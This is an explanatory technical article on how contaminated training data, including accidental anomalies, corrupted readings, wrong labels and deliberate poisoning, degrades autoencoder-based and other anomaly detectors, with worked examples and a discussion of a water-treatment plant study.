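# Deep anomaly detection with contaminated training data: how the damage arises, and how robust autoencoders try to resist it

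## Anomaly detectors, autoencoders and the kinds of noise in training data

Anomaly detection means finding observations that do not fit the rest of the data. Banks use it to catch fraudulent card payments, network operators to catch intrusions, and manufacturers to find damaged parts. A detector takes a sample (a payment, an image, one line of a sensor log) and gives it a number, the anomaly score, which should be high for odd samples and low for ordinary ones. Deep anomaly detectors compute that score with a neural network.

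*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". If the normal data have density p₀(x), the anomalies are the points where p₀(x) is at or below a small threshold τ. This definition covers both rare products of the normal process, such as a day of record water demand, and products of a different process, such as an attack on the pumps. Research on contaminated training data mostly concerns the second kind, where a different process produced the whole sample. Samples from the process that the detector should model are called normal samples, or "inliers" in some papers.

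Most anomaly detectors learn from normal data only and treat whatever departs from the learned pattern as suspect, because it is seldom practical to train a classifier on labelled examples of both classes. Ruff and colleagues point out that labelled anomalies often do not exist, and that the few available rarely cover all the ways things can go wrong. Anomalies also change. In *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection*, Chalapathy and Chawla (2019) describe the Maroochy water plant, where the anomaly had changed so much that it went unnoticed for a long time while untreated sewage leaked into local waterways.

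Much of the work on this problem uses data from a small but real water plant, the Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) testbed. *DAICS* (2020) describes a log with one record per second over eleven days, each containing 25 sensor readings and the states of 26 actuators, such as valves and pumps. The plant ran normally for seven days. Over the next four, the experimenters launched 36 attacks, the first of which opened a valve for 15 minutes to make a tank overflow. Researchers usually train a detector on the seven normal days and test whether it finds the attacks in the other four.

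### Why nobody can promise a clean training set

All of this assumes that the days used for training really were normal. Researchers call such a training set "clean". Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, judge that this assumption rarely holds, since nobody knows in advance which samples are anomalies. Removing every anomaly from the log before training would itself require a working anomaly detector.

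*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) describes how bad records get into a plant's "normal" archive. Engineers assemble training data from alarm logs, operators' notes, preprocessing scripts and exports of the historian (the database that stores a plant's past readings). An attack can remain in the data because no one labelled it, because its recorded start and end times do not match the readings, or because someone merged two exports carelessly. An intruder with access to the historian could also change the stored values.

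Even benchmark data have such flaws. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) reports that one SWaT attack has start and end points that match no event in the official attack list, and that the stated cause of another matches no channel in the data. Those errors concern the attack days, but the normal days have oddities too. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) drops the first 2% of SWaT's normal record because the plant was still warming up.

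### The autoencoder, and how its errors become alarms

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its first half, the encoder E, takes a sample x, say the 51 numbers in one record of the log, and turns it into a shorter list of numbers z, the latent code. The other half, the decoder D, takes z and produces a rebuilt version of the record, x̂ = D(E(x)). Training starts from random weights. The network rebuilds a batch of samples, an optimiser measures how far the rebuilt versions lie from the originals, and it then nudges all the weights in the direction that shrinks the gap. After many passes through the data (epochs), the weights approximately minimise

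(1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − D(E(xᵢ))‖²

where n is the number of training samples. Designers usually add a term that penalises overly complicated solutions.

The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, which is the distance between a sample and its rebuilt version. Ruff and colleagues square this distance, while Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, square it only in the training loss. Squaring the score does not change which samples rank highest.

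An autoencoder can detect anomalies because its code is shorter than its input. Without this constraint, the best solution would be to copy every input exactly, and the error would be zero for normal and anomalous samples alike. With a short code, the network has to use regularities in the data, such as how flow depends on how far a valve is open.

In a plant with two readings, valve opening v and flow f, suppose that normal operation always gives f = 2v. Every normal record then lies on a line, so a code of one number is enough to give its position. The record (3, 6) lies on the line, so the network rebuilds it perfectly. If the valve reads 3 but the flow reads only 1, perhaps because of a leak, the network rebuilds the record as the nearest point on the line, (1, 2), and the squared error is (3 − 1)² + (1 − 2)² = 5. One weakness of this method is that the record (30, 60) also gets an error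 of zero, even if no valve opens that far, because it fits the learned relationship.

Autoencoders in practice do not always compress their input. The one that Ozbek and colleagues selected for SWaT has layers of 256, 128 and 64 units for an input of only 44 channels. Because even the narrowest listed layer is wider than the input, other restraints, such as randomly switching off units during training, have to replace the compression used in the toy example.

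To turn scores into alarms, the operator chooses a threshold τ and flags every record that scores at or above it. One option is to set τ from the training scores, for example so that 1% of the training records would exceed it. At one record per second, that means about 864 flagged records on a normal day. Another option is to choose the threshold that works best on a separate set of labelled examples. Ozbek and colleagues do this with an uncontaminated labelled validation set, and they concede that this may be optimistic compared with real workflows.

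### Other detectors

A *one-class network* has no decoder. It maps each sample to a point φ(x) in some feature space, and training pulls all those points towards a fixed centre c. The distance from c is the anomaly score. The best-known version, Deep SVDD, minimises the average of ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² over the training set. The network can learn to send every input to c, and designers guard against this by restricting the architecture or adding a reconstruction term. One-class networks are based on the one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the training data and has a setting ν that caps the share of training points left outside. A larger ν allows for some contamination. On a thyroid dataset with about 2.5% unlabelled anomalies, Ruff and colleagues set ν at 0.15, slightly above the roughly 12% of people they took to be at risk, partly to allow for contamination.

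The *isolation forest*, which is not a neural network, splits the data at random. It picks a channel, picks a split value between that channel's minimum and maximum, and repeats until a record is alone. Isolating an unusual record takes few splits, whereas isolating one in a dense region takes many. The splits form a tree, and a record's score comes from the average number of splits needed to isolate it over many trees. Ozbek and colleagues use 100 trees, each grown on 256 records.

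*Nearest-neighbour methods* do almost no training. They store the training records and score each record by comparing it with them. The simplest, KNN, uses the distance to the k-th closest stored record as the score (the fifth closest in the SWaT study). The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of the data around a record with the density around its neighbours. A value near 1 means the densities are similar, and a much larger value means the data are much sparser around the record than around its neighbours.

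*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the flat subspace that captures the most variation in the data and scores each sample by its squared distance from that subspace. In the valve-and-flow example above, the subspace is a line. An autoencoder with only linear layers recovers the same subspace as PCA, so an ordinary autoencoder can be seen as a nonlinear version of PCA. Several of the robust autoencoders build on robust PCA, which splits a data matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part that holds the gross errors.

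### Contamination as a mixture

Contamination is the presence of anomalies in a training set that someone treats as normal. The standard description is a mixture that goes back to the statistician Peter Huber's work on robust estimation. If P₀ is the distribution of normal samples and P₁ that of anomalies, then the training samples come from

P = (1 − ε)P₀ + εP₁

where ε is the contamination ratio. It is as if someone tossed a biased coin for each record, and with probability ε drew the record from the anomalous process. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) restricts ε to values below one half, a sensible condition given that a detector without labels has little besides majority status to tell it which process is the normal one.

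If the 15-minute valve attack had happened unnoticed during the seven normal days of the SWaT log, it would account for 900 of 604,800 records, an ε of about 0.15%. Patra and Ben Taieb report that studies of contamination usually test ε between 0 and 20%. They also cite an analysis of 57 datasets from *ADBench* (2022), a large benchmark of anomaly detectors, in which the median share of anomalies was 5% and nearly 70% of the datasets had less than 10%. These figures come from datasets with known labels, so they are weak evidence of the share of anomalies in an archive that nobody has audited.

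Two details about contamination levels can confuse readers. First, Ozbek and colleagues state their contamination budgets relative to the clean data, so their 10% budget for injected attacks adds one attack record for every ten clean ones, which makes ε 1/11, or about 9.1%. Second, common software libraries have a parameter named "contamination" that only sets the alarm threshold. The SWaT study fixed this parameter at 0.05 where it applied, regardless of the real contamination, and then chose its thresholds separately.

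Blind training means training a detector on P as if it were P₀. At best, the detector learns a good model of the wrong distribution, and depending on the method, it can lose anywhere from none to most of its performance. The threshold can also be wrong, even when the scores are good. Suppose 5% of the training records are anomalies and the detector ranks every one of them above every normal record. If the operator sets the threshold so that the top 1% of training records exceed it, four fifths of the anomalies fall below it.

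### Four ways for a log to be wrong

*Anomalous samples* are the case the mixture describes. Every number in the 900 records of the valve attack is accurate, but the plant was in a state the detector should flag.

*Corrupted values* are false readings recorded while the plant was behaving normally. A level sensor might stick at zero for an hour while the tank fills as usual. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* found real cases in WADI, a water-distribution testbed, where one channel sits at zero throughout the 14 days of normal data and another changed calibration between files. The paper's remedy was to clip every reading to within ten standard deviations of its mean. Ordinary measurement noise is a small random error on every reading that averages out to zero. A stuck sensor instead puts a large error in one entry of a record and leaves the other 50 intact, so discarding the whole record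 would waste good data.

A *wrong label* is a mistake in the annotation, not in the readings. If an attack ran from 10:05 to 10:20 but the operator recorded it as 10:00 to 10:15, the 300 records from the last five minutes of the attack are labelled "normal", and the 300 records of normal operation from the five minutes before it are labelled "attack".

*Poisoning* is deliberate contamination by an adversary. Someone who plans to open that valve next month and can write to the historian might add records of the open valve to the normal archive so that the next version of the detector accepts them. The formula is the same as for accidental contamination, but the adversary chooses P₁ and can make it hard to spot. Ozbek and colleagues use a simple imitation of this, adding the attack records closest to the average normal record. They stress that this is a heuristic and that an informed attacker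 could do more damage.

For a detector that trains on normal data only, a wrong "normal" label and contamination are the same thing. The autoencoder's training loss uses no labels and treats every record in the training set as an example to reproduce. *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (2026) makes this explicit by giving every sample in the supposedly normal set the label 0 while allowing that an unknown fraction ε of them are anomalies. In the example, the 300 mislabelled attack records pass the filter and enter the training set, just as they would if nobody had noticed the attack. The 300 normal records labelled "attack" drop out, which slightly shrinks the training set and adds no anomalies. Such mistakes matter much more for methods that also learn from labelled anomalies, because the mislabelled records then train the network to give high scores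 to normal operation.

### Searching the training set or scoring new data

The plant's engineers might want to search last year's log for attacks that everyone missed. The log is then both the training set and the data they score, and the scoring is transductive. Or they might want a trained model that scores new records as they arrive, which is inductive scoring.

scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, the user guide for a popular Python library, ties this distinction to the state of the training data. "Outlier detection" there means working with a polluted training set, and "novelty detection" means training on clean data and judging new observations. The pairing is convenient, but a plant that trains on a contaminated archive and then scores live data fits neither half of it. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GradStop*, note that detectors built for contaminated data can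 do both jobs, provided that the new data resemble the old.

*Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) lists seven detectors, including LOF, KNN and PCA, that were originally transductive and had to be adapted for an inductive comparison. In scikit-learn, LOF by default scores only its own training set. A user can switch it to scoring new data, but the guide warns against then using it on the training records because the results would be wrong. Each training record would be counted as its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero.

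This difference matters when the training data is contaminated. A network that has memorised one attack record may miss that record when it searches its own training set and still catch a different attack the next day. Good results under one protocol therefore do not guarantee good results under the other.

### AUROC, average precision and F1

Suppose a detector scores ten records, three of which are attacks.

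| Rank | Score | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | attack |
| 2 | 7.4 | normal |
| 3 | 6.8 | attack |
| 4 | 3.0 | normal |
| 5 | 2.2 | normal |
| 6 | 1.9 | attack |
| 7 | 1.1 | normal |
| 8 | 0.8 | normal |
| 9 | 0.5 | normal |
| 10 | 0.3 | normal |

AUROC is the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal sample. Three attacks and seven normal records make 21 pairs. The top attack outscores all seven normal records, the attack at rank 3 outscores six, and the one at rank 6 outscores four, so AUROC = 17/21 ≈ 0.81. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank things backwards. (The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of attacks caught against the share of normal records flagged, over all thresholds.)

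Precision is the share of flagged records that really are attacks. Average precision is the mean of the precision values recorded at each attack, going down the list from the top: here 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which average about 0.72. It approximates the area under the precision-recall curve, so it is also called AUPRC. Chance level here is 0.3, the share of attacks in the list. If a paper counts the normal class as positive, chance level on the same list becomes 0.7, so average precision is hard to interpret without knowing which class is positive.

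AUROC and average precision diverge when anomalies are rare. Replacing each normal record in the table with ten copies of itself leaves AUROC at 0.81, because each attack still outscores the same share of normal records. Average precision drops to about 0.42, because ten false alarms now rank between the first attack and the second. Ruff and colleagues warn that AUROC can look too optimistic on very unbalanced data, and suggest reporting both measures when neither is clearly preferable.

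F1 needs a threshold. It combines precision with recall, the share of all attacks that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a threshold of 5, the detector flags the top three records and catches two of the three attacks, so precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3. With a threshold of 1.5, it flags six records and catches all three attacks, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is still 2/3. A plant operator is unlikely to consider these settings equivalent, because the first misses an attack and the second raises three false alarms.

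F1 also has no fixed chance level, so low values are hard to interpret. In the SWaT study, one detector reached a precision of 0.1130 and a recall of 0.9218, for an F1 of 0.2013. Attacks make up 12.14% of that data, so flagging every record would have given an F1 of about 0.217. Ozbek and colleagues left the detector out of their comparison because its scores appeared to be reversed.

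## Why anomalies in the training set get learned as normal

An anomaly in the training set does harm because ordinary training trains the network to reproduce it. The 900 records of the valve attack, left unnoticed in the plant's normal archive, have the same weight in the training loss as any other records. Early in training, the network rebuilds them badly, and squaring the errors makes large ones count disproportionately. A record rebuilt with an error of 5 units adds 25 to the sum, while one with an error of 1 adds 1. The optimiser can therefore often cut the loss more by improving one attack record than by improving several normal ones.

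Tan, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *MSS-PAE* that minimising squared error amounts to assuming that errors follow a Gaussian distribution with the same variance for every sample and every reading. If that variance is 1, an error of 5 is about 160,000 times less probable than an error of 1, so minimising squared error strongly favours models that avoid errors that large.

The network also needs enough capacity to respond to this pull, and deep networks usually have it, since they can fit even random training data. Once the weights have changed to reconstruct the attack records well, they also reconstruct similar records well, so next month's valve attack gets a low error and raises no alarm.

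Anomalies are few, which limits their influence on an autoencoder's training, but they can still have a large influence if their errors are large. Which effect is stronger depends on the case. Autoencoders are usually expected to learn anomalies poorly. Tan and colleagues give the standard reasoning that normal samples are easy to learn because they are plentiful and alike, whereas anomalies are learned poorly because they are few and different.

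### A worked example with two axes

Suppose every normal sample lies at (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and every anomaly at (0, 5) or (0, −5), with both signs equally common. Like PCA, a linear autoencoder whose code is a single number fits one line through the origin and reconstructs each sample as the nearest point on that line.

Let θ be the angle between that line and the x axis. A normal sample has squared error sin²θ, and an anomaly has 25 cos²θ. With contamination ratio ε, the average loss is

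(1 − ε) sin²θ + 25ε cos²θ = 25ε + (1 − 26ε) sin²θ

If 1 − 26ε is positive, the loss is lowest at θ = 0, and the line runs along the x axis, where the normal samples are. If it is negative, the loss is lowest at θ = 90°, and the line runs along the y axis. The switch happens at ε = 1/26, or about 3.8%. In a training set of 1,000 samples, the line stays on the x axis with up to 38 anomalies and moves to the y axis with 39 or more.

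| | ε = 3% | ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss with the line on the x axis | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Average loss with the line on the y axis | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Line after training | x axis | y axis |
| Score of a normal sample | 0 | 1 |
| Score of an anomaly | 25 | 0 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0 |

At 5% contamination, the detector ranks every normal sample as more anomalous than every anomaly. Statisticians call the two parts of this failure masking, in which anomalies hide one another, and swamping, in which they make normal samples look anomalous. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly scoring, describes how groups of anomalies cause swamping by pulling the mean and covariance of the data towards themselves, so that normal points become outliers.

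The tipping point falls as the anomalies get farther away. At distance r it is 1/(1 + r²), which is 20% at distance 2 and about 1% at distance 10. So the anomalies that are easiest to catch after clean training do the most damage when they are in the training set. Losses that grow more slowly than squared error weaken this effect, and some robust autoencoders use them.

The sudden jump occurs because the one-number code forces a choice between the axes. Larger networks may degrade more gradually. The same mechanism can operate without a neural network. Mozharovskyi and Valla (2024), in *Anomaly detection using data depth*, use the mean and covariance to draw an elliptical boundary around simulated measurements from a production line. When the boundary is trained on 500 clean points, all four test anomalies fall outside it. When it is trained on about 25 points, including the four anomalies,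 the ellipse stretches until all four fall inside. Projection depth, a robust alternative, still detects them.

### Harm through the threshold

Contamination can also raise the alarm threshold, so the detector misses attacks that it ranks correctly. This can happen even when operators set the threshold on a calibration set of supposedly normal records held out from training, if that set contains anomalies.

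Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, studied this effect in conformal prediction, a method that turns scores into alarms with a guaranteed false-alarm rate when the calibration data are clean. For a new record it computes

p = (1 + number of calibration records that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

where n is the size of the calibration set, and it raises an alarm if p is at or below the target rate. With 999 calibration records and a 1% target, a record triggers an alarm only if at most nine calibration records match or beat its score. If 30 unnoticed anomalies hold the top scores in the calibration set, a new attack has to outscore at least 21 of them.

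Bashari and colleagues tested this on six image datasets, using the same detector throughout, so only the calibration data differed. With a 1% target, the actual false-alarm rate was 0.8%, 0.5% and 0.4% at 1%, 3% and 5% contamination. With clean calibration data, the detector would have caught 1.17, 1.55 and 1.96 times as many anomalies on average. At 5% contamination, deleting the highest-scoring 5% of the calibration set raised the false-alarm rate to 3.6%, because some of the deleted samples were normal. Labelling the 50 highest-scoring samples and removing only the confirmed anomalies worked much better, raising detection to 1.79 times the level with the contaminated set.

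The threshold rises only if the detector still gives anomalies higher scores than normal samples. In the two-axis example at 5% contamination, it gives them lower scores, so anomalies in the calibration set reduce the threshold. The detector then raises more false alarms than intended while still missing the attacks.

The two kinds of damage need different fixes, because better calibration cannot correct a ranking that training on contaminated data has made worse. Experiments do not always measure both. The SWaT study used a clean validation set, so it does not measure the damage that a contaminated calibration set would add.

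### What makes contamination worse, and what makes it harmless

Clustered anomalies do more damage than scattered ones. In the example, all anomalies share one axis. If they were instead split evenly among ten axes, still at distance 5, the line would leave the normal axis only once ε exceeded 10/35, or about 29%. Clustering also harms detectors that estimate density. If normal operation spreads evenly over 100 states and every attack puts the plant in the same extra state, then at 5% contamination each normal state holds 0.95% of the log and the attack state holds 5%, which makes it the most common state in the data.

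Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*, tested how the clustering and frequency of anomalies affect eight detectors, using 25,685 datasets built from 19 real ones and one synthetic one. They measured clustering by comparing the variance of the normal samples with that of the anomalies. Performance fell as anomalies became more clustered or more frequent. The isolation forest's average result corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75 over all the usable datasets and about 0.68 on those with strongly clustered anomalies. One detector, which scores points by the angles to their neighbours, still performed well when anomalies were clustered. All eight detectors were shallow, so the study is only indirect evidence about autoencoders.

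A larger code lets the autoencoder reconstruct anomalies as well as normal samples. With a code of two numbers, the autoencoder in the example copies every input and detects nothing, however small ε is. But *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network with too little capacity may keep only the directions that all groups of normal data share, and then score valid normal samples as anomalous. Training length matters too. Networks tend to fit normal samples first, which Kim and Kim (2026) analyse as the "inlier-memorization effect" in *What Drives the Inlier-Memorization Effect?*, and extra epochs give them time to fit the anomalies.

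The harm also depends on which anomalies the operator wants to catch later. After the line has turned to the y axis, a new anomaly at (0, 7) gets a score of zero. One at (3, 3) gets a score of 9, the same as before the switch and still far above the normal samples' score of 1. Contamination is therefore fairly harmless when the hidden anomalies are unlike the later ones, and also when they are too few or too scattered for a small code to represent. A missed anomaly does not prove contamination, because an autoencoder trained on clean data can also miss anomalies, like the record (30, 60) in the valve-and-flow example. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that fully trained linear autoencoders always have such blind spots, and they find them in nonlinear ones too.

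### The training set as a memory

Wu, Zhao and Tian (2022), in *Understanding and Mitigating Data Contamination in Deep Anomaly Detection*, offer a more general explanation of why the harm falls on lookalikes. Let L(x; θ) be the anomaly score that a network with weights θ gives to an input x, and let training minimise the sum of the scores over the training set. Each small step of gradient descent moves the weights against the sum of the gradients ∇L(xᵢ; θ). That step changes the score of any other input x by an amount that depends on how well its own gradient lines up with the sum. Adding up these changes over the whole of training, from time 0 to T, gives

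L(x; θ_T) ≈ L(x; θ₀) + Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, xᵢ) = −∫₀ᵀ ⟨∇L(x; θₜ), ∇L(xᵢ; θₜ)⟩ dt

The function K is a kernel that measures how similarly the network treats two samples. If the weight changes that lower the score of xᵢ also tend to lower the score of x, then K(x, xᵢ) is negative, and training on xᵢ makes x look more normal. A single hidden attack record thus lowers the scores of future attacks that resemble it. The formula explains this behaviour but is little use for forecasting, because K depends on the path that the weights take during training. (The paper's prose calls the sum "large" for normal inputs, but given the minus sign, it must mean large and negative.)

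Wu and colleagues also study how fast detection declines as ε grows. They treat the detector as a probability model π and measure its discriminating power as the average of log π over normal samples minus the average over anomalies. Assuming the network fits the contaminated mixture exactly, they prove that this gap shrinks at least quadratically in ε. Their bound is steepest at ε = 0, so the first few anomalies do the most damage.

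A small calculation shows the same pattern. Suppose the normal process produces a certain state once in a million records and the attack always produces it. The gap is about 13.8 with clean data, 4.6 at 1% contamination and 2.9 at 5%. It stays positive, so such a detector would still rank attacks correctly, but by a much smaller margin. The theorem can't provide these numbers because it establishes only that suitable constants exist, and large enough constants make the bound trivially true.

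The proposed remedy uses a few labelled anomalies. Training minimises the usual loss on the contaminated data minus λ times the loss on the labelled anomalies, which raises the anomaly scores of similar samples. On heartbeat recordings with 100 anomalies hidden among 2,500 normal training samples, blind training reached an average precision of 0.867, and 20 labelled anomalies raised it to 0.980. On recordings of human movement, average precision rose from 0.817 to 0.969. These gains are large given a chance level of 0.5 in both tests, but the labelled, hidden and test anomalies all came from the same classes, which is the most favourable case for a method that relies on similarity to the labelled anomalies.

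The paper's image results are harder to interpret. In the test on handwritten digits, 9,000 of the 10,000 test samples are anomalies, so random anomaly scores would already give a result of 0.9. Blind training scored between 0.955 and 1.000, which leaves little room to see harm or improvement.

### Replacing the average

Machine-learning researchers call training on the average loss empirical risk minimisation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Diminishing Empirical Risk Minimization for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, argue that this principle is itself part of the problem. Equal weights of 1/N look neutral, but an anomaly with a large loss contributes more to the total than a normal sample does. They replace the average with

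exp( (1/N) Σᵢ log(t·fᵢ) )

where fᵢ is the loss of sample i and t is a positive setting. This expression is t times the geometric mean of the losses. In its gradient, each sample's weight is proportional to 1/fᵢ, so a sample with twice the loss gets half the weight.

In the two-axis example, the new objective is proportional to (sin²θ)^(1−ε) × (25 cos²θ)^ε. The 25 is now only a constant factor, so where the line ends up depends on its starting angle and no longer on the distance of the anomalies. At 5% contamination, if training simply turns the line in whichever direction lowers the objective, the line reaches the normal axis from any starting angle below about 77°. From a steeper angle it ends on the anomalies' axis, because the anomalies already have small errors there and the weighting favours points with small errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments depend mainly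 on anomalies having the larger loss.

Wang and colleagues say that t controls how strongly their method suppresses anomalies. The algebra does not support this, because t multiplies every weight equally and leaves their ratios unchanged. That probably explains why their results barely changed when they varied t from 0.001 to 10.

They tested the method on 18 datasets, training two autoencoders together and using the sum of their errors as the score. They report a mean AUROC of 0.881, against 0.868 for the best competing method and 0.855 for the isolation forest. For three datasets, however, the means and standard deviations listed for the new method in this comparison are the same as those listed for a plain single autoencoder in the paper's ablation study. Replacing them with the ablation study's figures for the new method lowers the mean to 0.876.

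The same pair of autoencoders with the ordinary average loss scored 0.855. The new loss did better on 16 of the 18 datasets, mostly by small margins. Nearly half of the total gain came from one dataset, shuttle, where AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.981.

### A rare normal mode or an attack?

Every remedy requires deciding which samples to distrust, and the data alone are not always enough to decide this. Suppose a plant's log has 1,000 records, with 950 in one group and 50 in a tight cluster elsewhere. The 50 could come from a weekly cleaning cycle, which is normal operation, or from an intruder. In the first case, ε = 0 and the normal distribution P₀ has two modes. In the second, ε = 5% and P₀ has one mode. The overall distribution P is the same in both cases, so a method that uses only the records will treat them alike and be wrong in one of them.

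Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make the broader point that there are infinitely many ways to divide one distribution into a normal part with 95% of the probability and an anomalous part with the rest. Choosing the regions of lowest density is not a neutral solution, because density depends on how the data are recorded. If a reading x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, every value has the same density. If the sensor reports x² instead, the density is lowest near 1, and a density rule would flag those values first. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that detectors need explicit assumptions about what counts as anomalous.

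Factories face the same problem. *TailedCore* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2025) considers a single detector trained on photographs of many products. Some products have only one, four or 20 images, and some images of the common products show unnoticed defects. An existing cleaning method discards the 15% of image patches that look most unusual, which removes most of the rare products along with the defects. Another method keeps varied patches, so it preserves both the rare products and the defects. *TailedCore* separates the two by comparing whole images, since a small defect changes an image much less than a different product does. It still assumes that every image of a rare product is normal.

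Most methods rely on one or more of four assumptions, and these can give opposite verdicts on the cluster of 50.

| Assumption about anomalies | Verdict on the cluster of 50 | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| They are rare | Anomalous, if the method distrusts the most unusual 5% | A normal mode is rare, or attacks are frequent |
| They are scattered | Normal, because each record has many close neighbours | An attacker repeats the same attack |
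| They are hard to compress | Depends on whether the cluster fits the pattern of the other 950 | An attack respects the usual relations between readings |
| The network learns them late | Uncertain, because 50 similar records reinforce one another | The network learns a rare normal mode late too |

Patra and Ben Taieb object that many existing remedies, including methods that rely on anomalies being rare, require the contamination ratio (the share of anomalies in the training data), which is typically unknown. Masakuna and colleagues avoid that requirement by tracking how well an autoencoder rebuilds each sample early in training and assuming that anomalies fall in sparse regions of those measurements. Their method depends on when the autoencoder learns each sample as well as on how scattered the anomalies are. Kim and Kim find that the strength and persistence of the timing effect depend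 on the data distribution and on the network's initial weights.

Information from outside the log, such as the plant's maintenance calendar, can settle the question by showing whether a cleaning cycle was running when the sensors recorded those 50 readings.

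## What experiments measure: anomalous samples, corrupted values and wrong labels

In the two-axis example, contamination has no effect until it passes a tipping point, and then it ruins the detector. Measurements on real data are messier. The same 1% of attack records can halve one detector's F1 and barely change another's. Some published tests show no harm because the detector hardly worked even without contamination.

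### Eleven detectors on the water-plant log

The SWaT study is the most relevant to plants like the one in the running example. After preprocessing, Ozbek and colleagues had 395,298 normal records and 54,621 attack records. For ten of their eleven detectors, they shuffled these records and split them into training (70%), validation (15%) and test (15%) folds. They trained the detectors on the training fold's roughly 277,000 normal records and drew contamination from its roughly 38,000 attack records.

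Ozbek and colleagues contaminated the training set in three ways. Random injection adds attack records picked at random, and similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records closest to the average normal record. Feature noise slightly perturbs some of the normal records instead of adding attacks. They applied each method at 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean training set, with three random seeds. There were 429 training runs in total, including the clean baselines. After every run, they chose a new alarm threshold using the clean validation records.

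The eleventh detector is an LSTM autoencoder that reconstructs windows of 30 consecutive records. An LSTM is a network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory of earlier steps. Shuffling the records would destroy the sequences, so this detector used its own data split, in time order.

| Detector | What it scores | Clean F1 | Largest loss of F1 | F1 at its worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
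| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction error over 30 records | 0.881 | 0.442 | 0.439 |
| LOF | Density compared with neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 | 0.216 |
| ABOD | Variation in the angles to neighbours | 0.874 | 0.674 | 0.200 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error of one record | 0.867 | 0.302 | 0.565 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth neighbour | 0.848 | 0.648 | 0.200 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary | 0.814 | 0.068 | 0.746 |
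| PCA | Distance from a flat subspace | 0.813 | 0.045 | 0.768 |
| HBOS | How rare each channel's value is | 0.771 | 0.007 | 0.764 |
| CBLOF | Distance to the main clusters | 0.754 | 0.182 | 0.572 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random splits | 0.733 | 0.000 | 0.733 |
| MCD | Distance from a robustly estimated centre | 0.726 | 0.126 | 0.600 |

The five detectors that perform best after training on clean data also lose the most when the training data is contaminated. At their worst, LOF, ABOD and KNN did no better than the 0.217 that flagging every record would score. The isolation forest never fell below its clean average, but that average was poor, since even after clean training it missed 42% of the attack records, compared with 20% for the LSTM autoencoder.

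Most of the collapse had occurred by the 1% budget, where random injection cut LOF's score from 0.876 to about 0.398, KNN's from 0.848 to 0.335, ABOD's from 0.874 to 0.305 and the LSTM autoencoder's from 0.881 to 0.440. But the plain autoencoder declined gradually and reached its lowest score, about 0.566, at 10% random injection.

A detector like KNN breaks so quickly because it scores a record only by its distance to the fifth-closest stored record, so a handful of stored records from an attack are enough to make the rest of that attack look normal. At the 1% budget, the experimenters injected about 2,770 attack records, or one for every 20 seconds of attack in the data. A 15-minute attack would contribute about 45 of them. KNN trained on a subsample of 50,000 records, which would leave about eight of the 45 if the subsampling came after the injection.

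The isolation forest grows each tree on 256 records, of which only two or three would be attack records at this budget. Those attack records are still unusual enough for a few random splits to isolate them. An autoencoder is somewhere in between, because it does not store records and has to shift weights that it shares with all the normal data to fit the attack records.

PCA's small loss seems at odds with the two-axis example, in which PCA fails. The preprocessing may partly explain this. The study rescales every channel to run from 0 to 1, which limits how far away an attack record can lie and therefore how much it can influence a squared-error fit. PCA also keeps enough directions here to cover 90% of the variance, so it does not have to choose between two axes.

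Similarity-targeted injection did less harm than random injection at low budgets, but LOF, KNN and ABOD failed at a 10% budget. Ozbek and colleagues attribute the delay to the selection rule, which picks records near the overall average, while these detectors depend on local structure. The supply of attack records also matters, because a 10% budget needs about 27,700 of the 38,000 available. Both injection methods then take almost three quarters of the records, so their choices largely overlap.

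### Near-copies of the test attacks

These losses are large partly because the study shuffled its data before splitting it. Consecutive seconds of an attack are nearly identical, and shuffling puts one second in the training fold and the next in the test fold. Ozbek and colleagues list this among their limitations.

It distorts the results in two ways. Clean scores are probably too high, because almost every normal test record has a near-copy in the training set. The measured damage from injection is probably too high as well, at least for a plant whose next attack will differ from its last one, because the detectors were trained on near-copies of the attacks used to test them. The study comes closer to measuring how well a detector catches attacks like those in its training data than to measuring the general effect of contamination.

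The LSTM autoencoder is tested on the second half of the attack period, in time order, but the records injected into its training set come from the shuffled fold, which covers the whole period. By this description, some of the injected seconds also occur in its test data. That overlap may partly explain why its performance halves at the 1% budget, so comparing this drop with the plain autoencoder's gentler decline is risky. The experimenters also appended the scattered seconds to the normal log before cutting it into windows of 30, so many of the contaminated windows may be sequences that the plant never produced.

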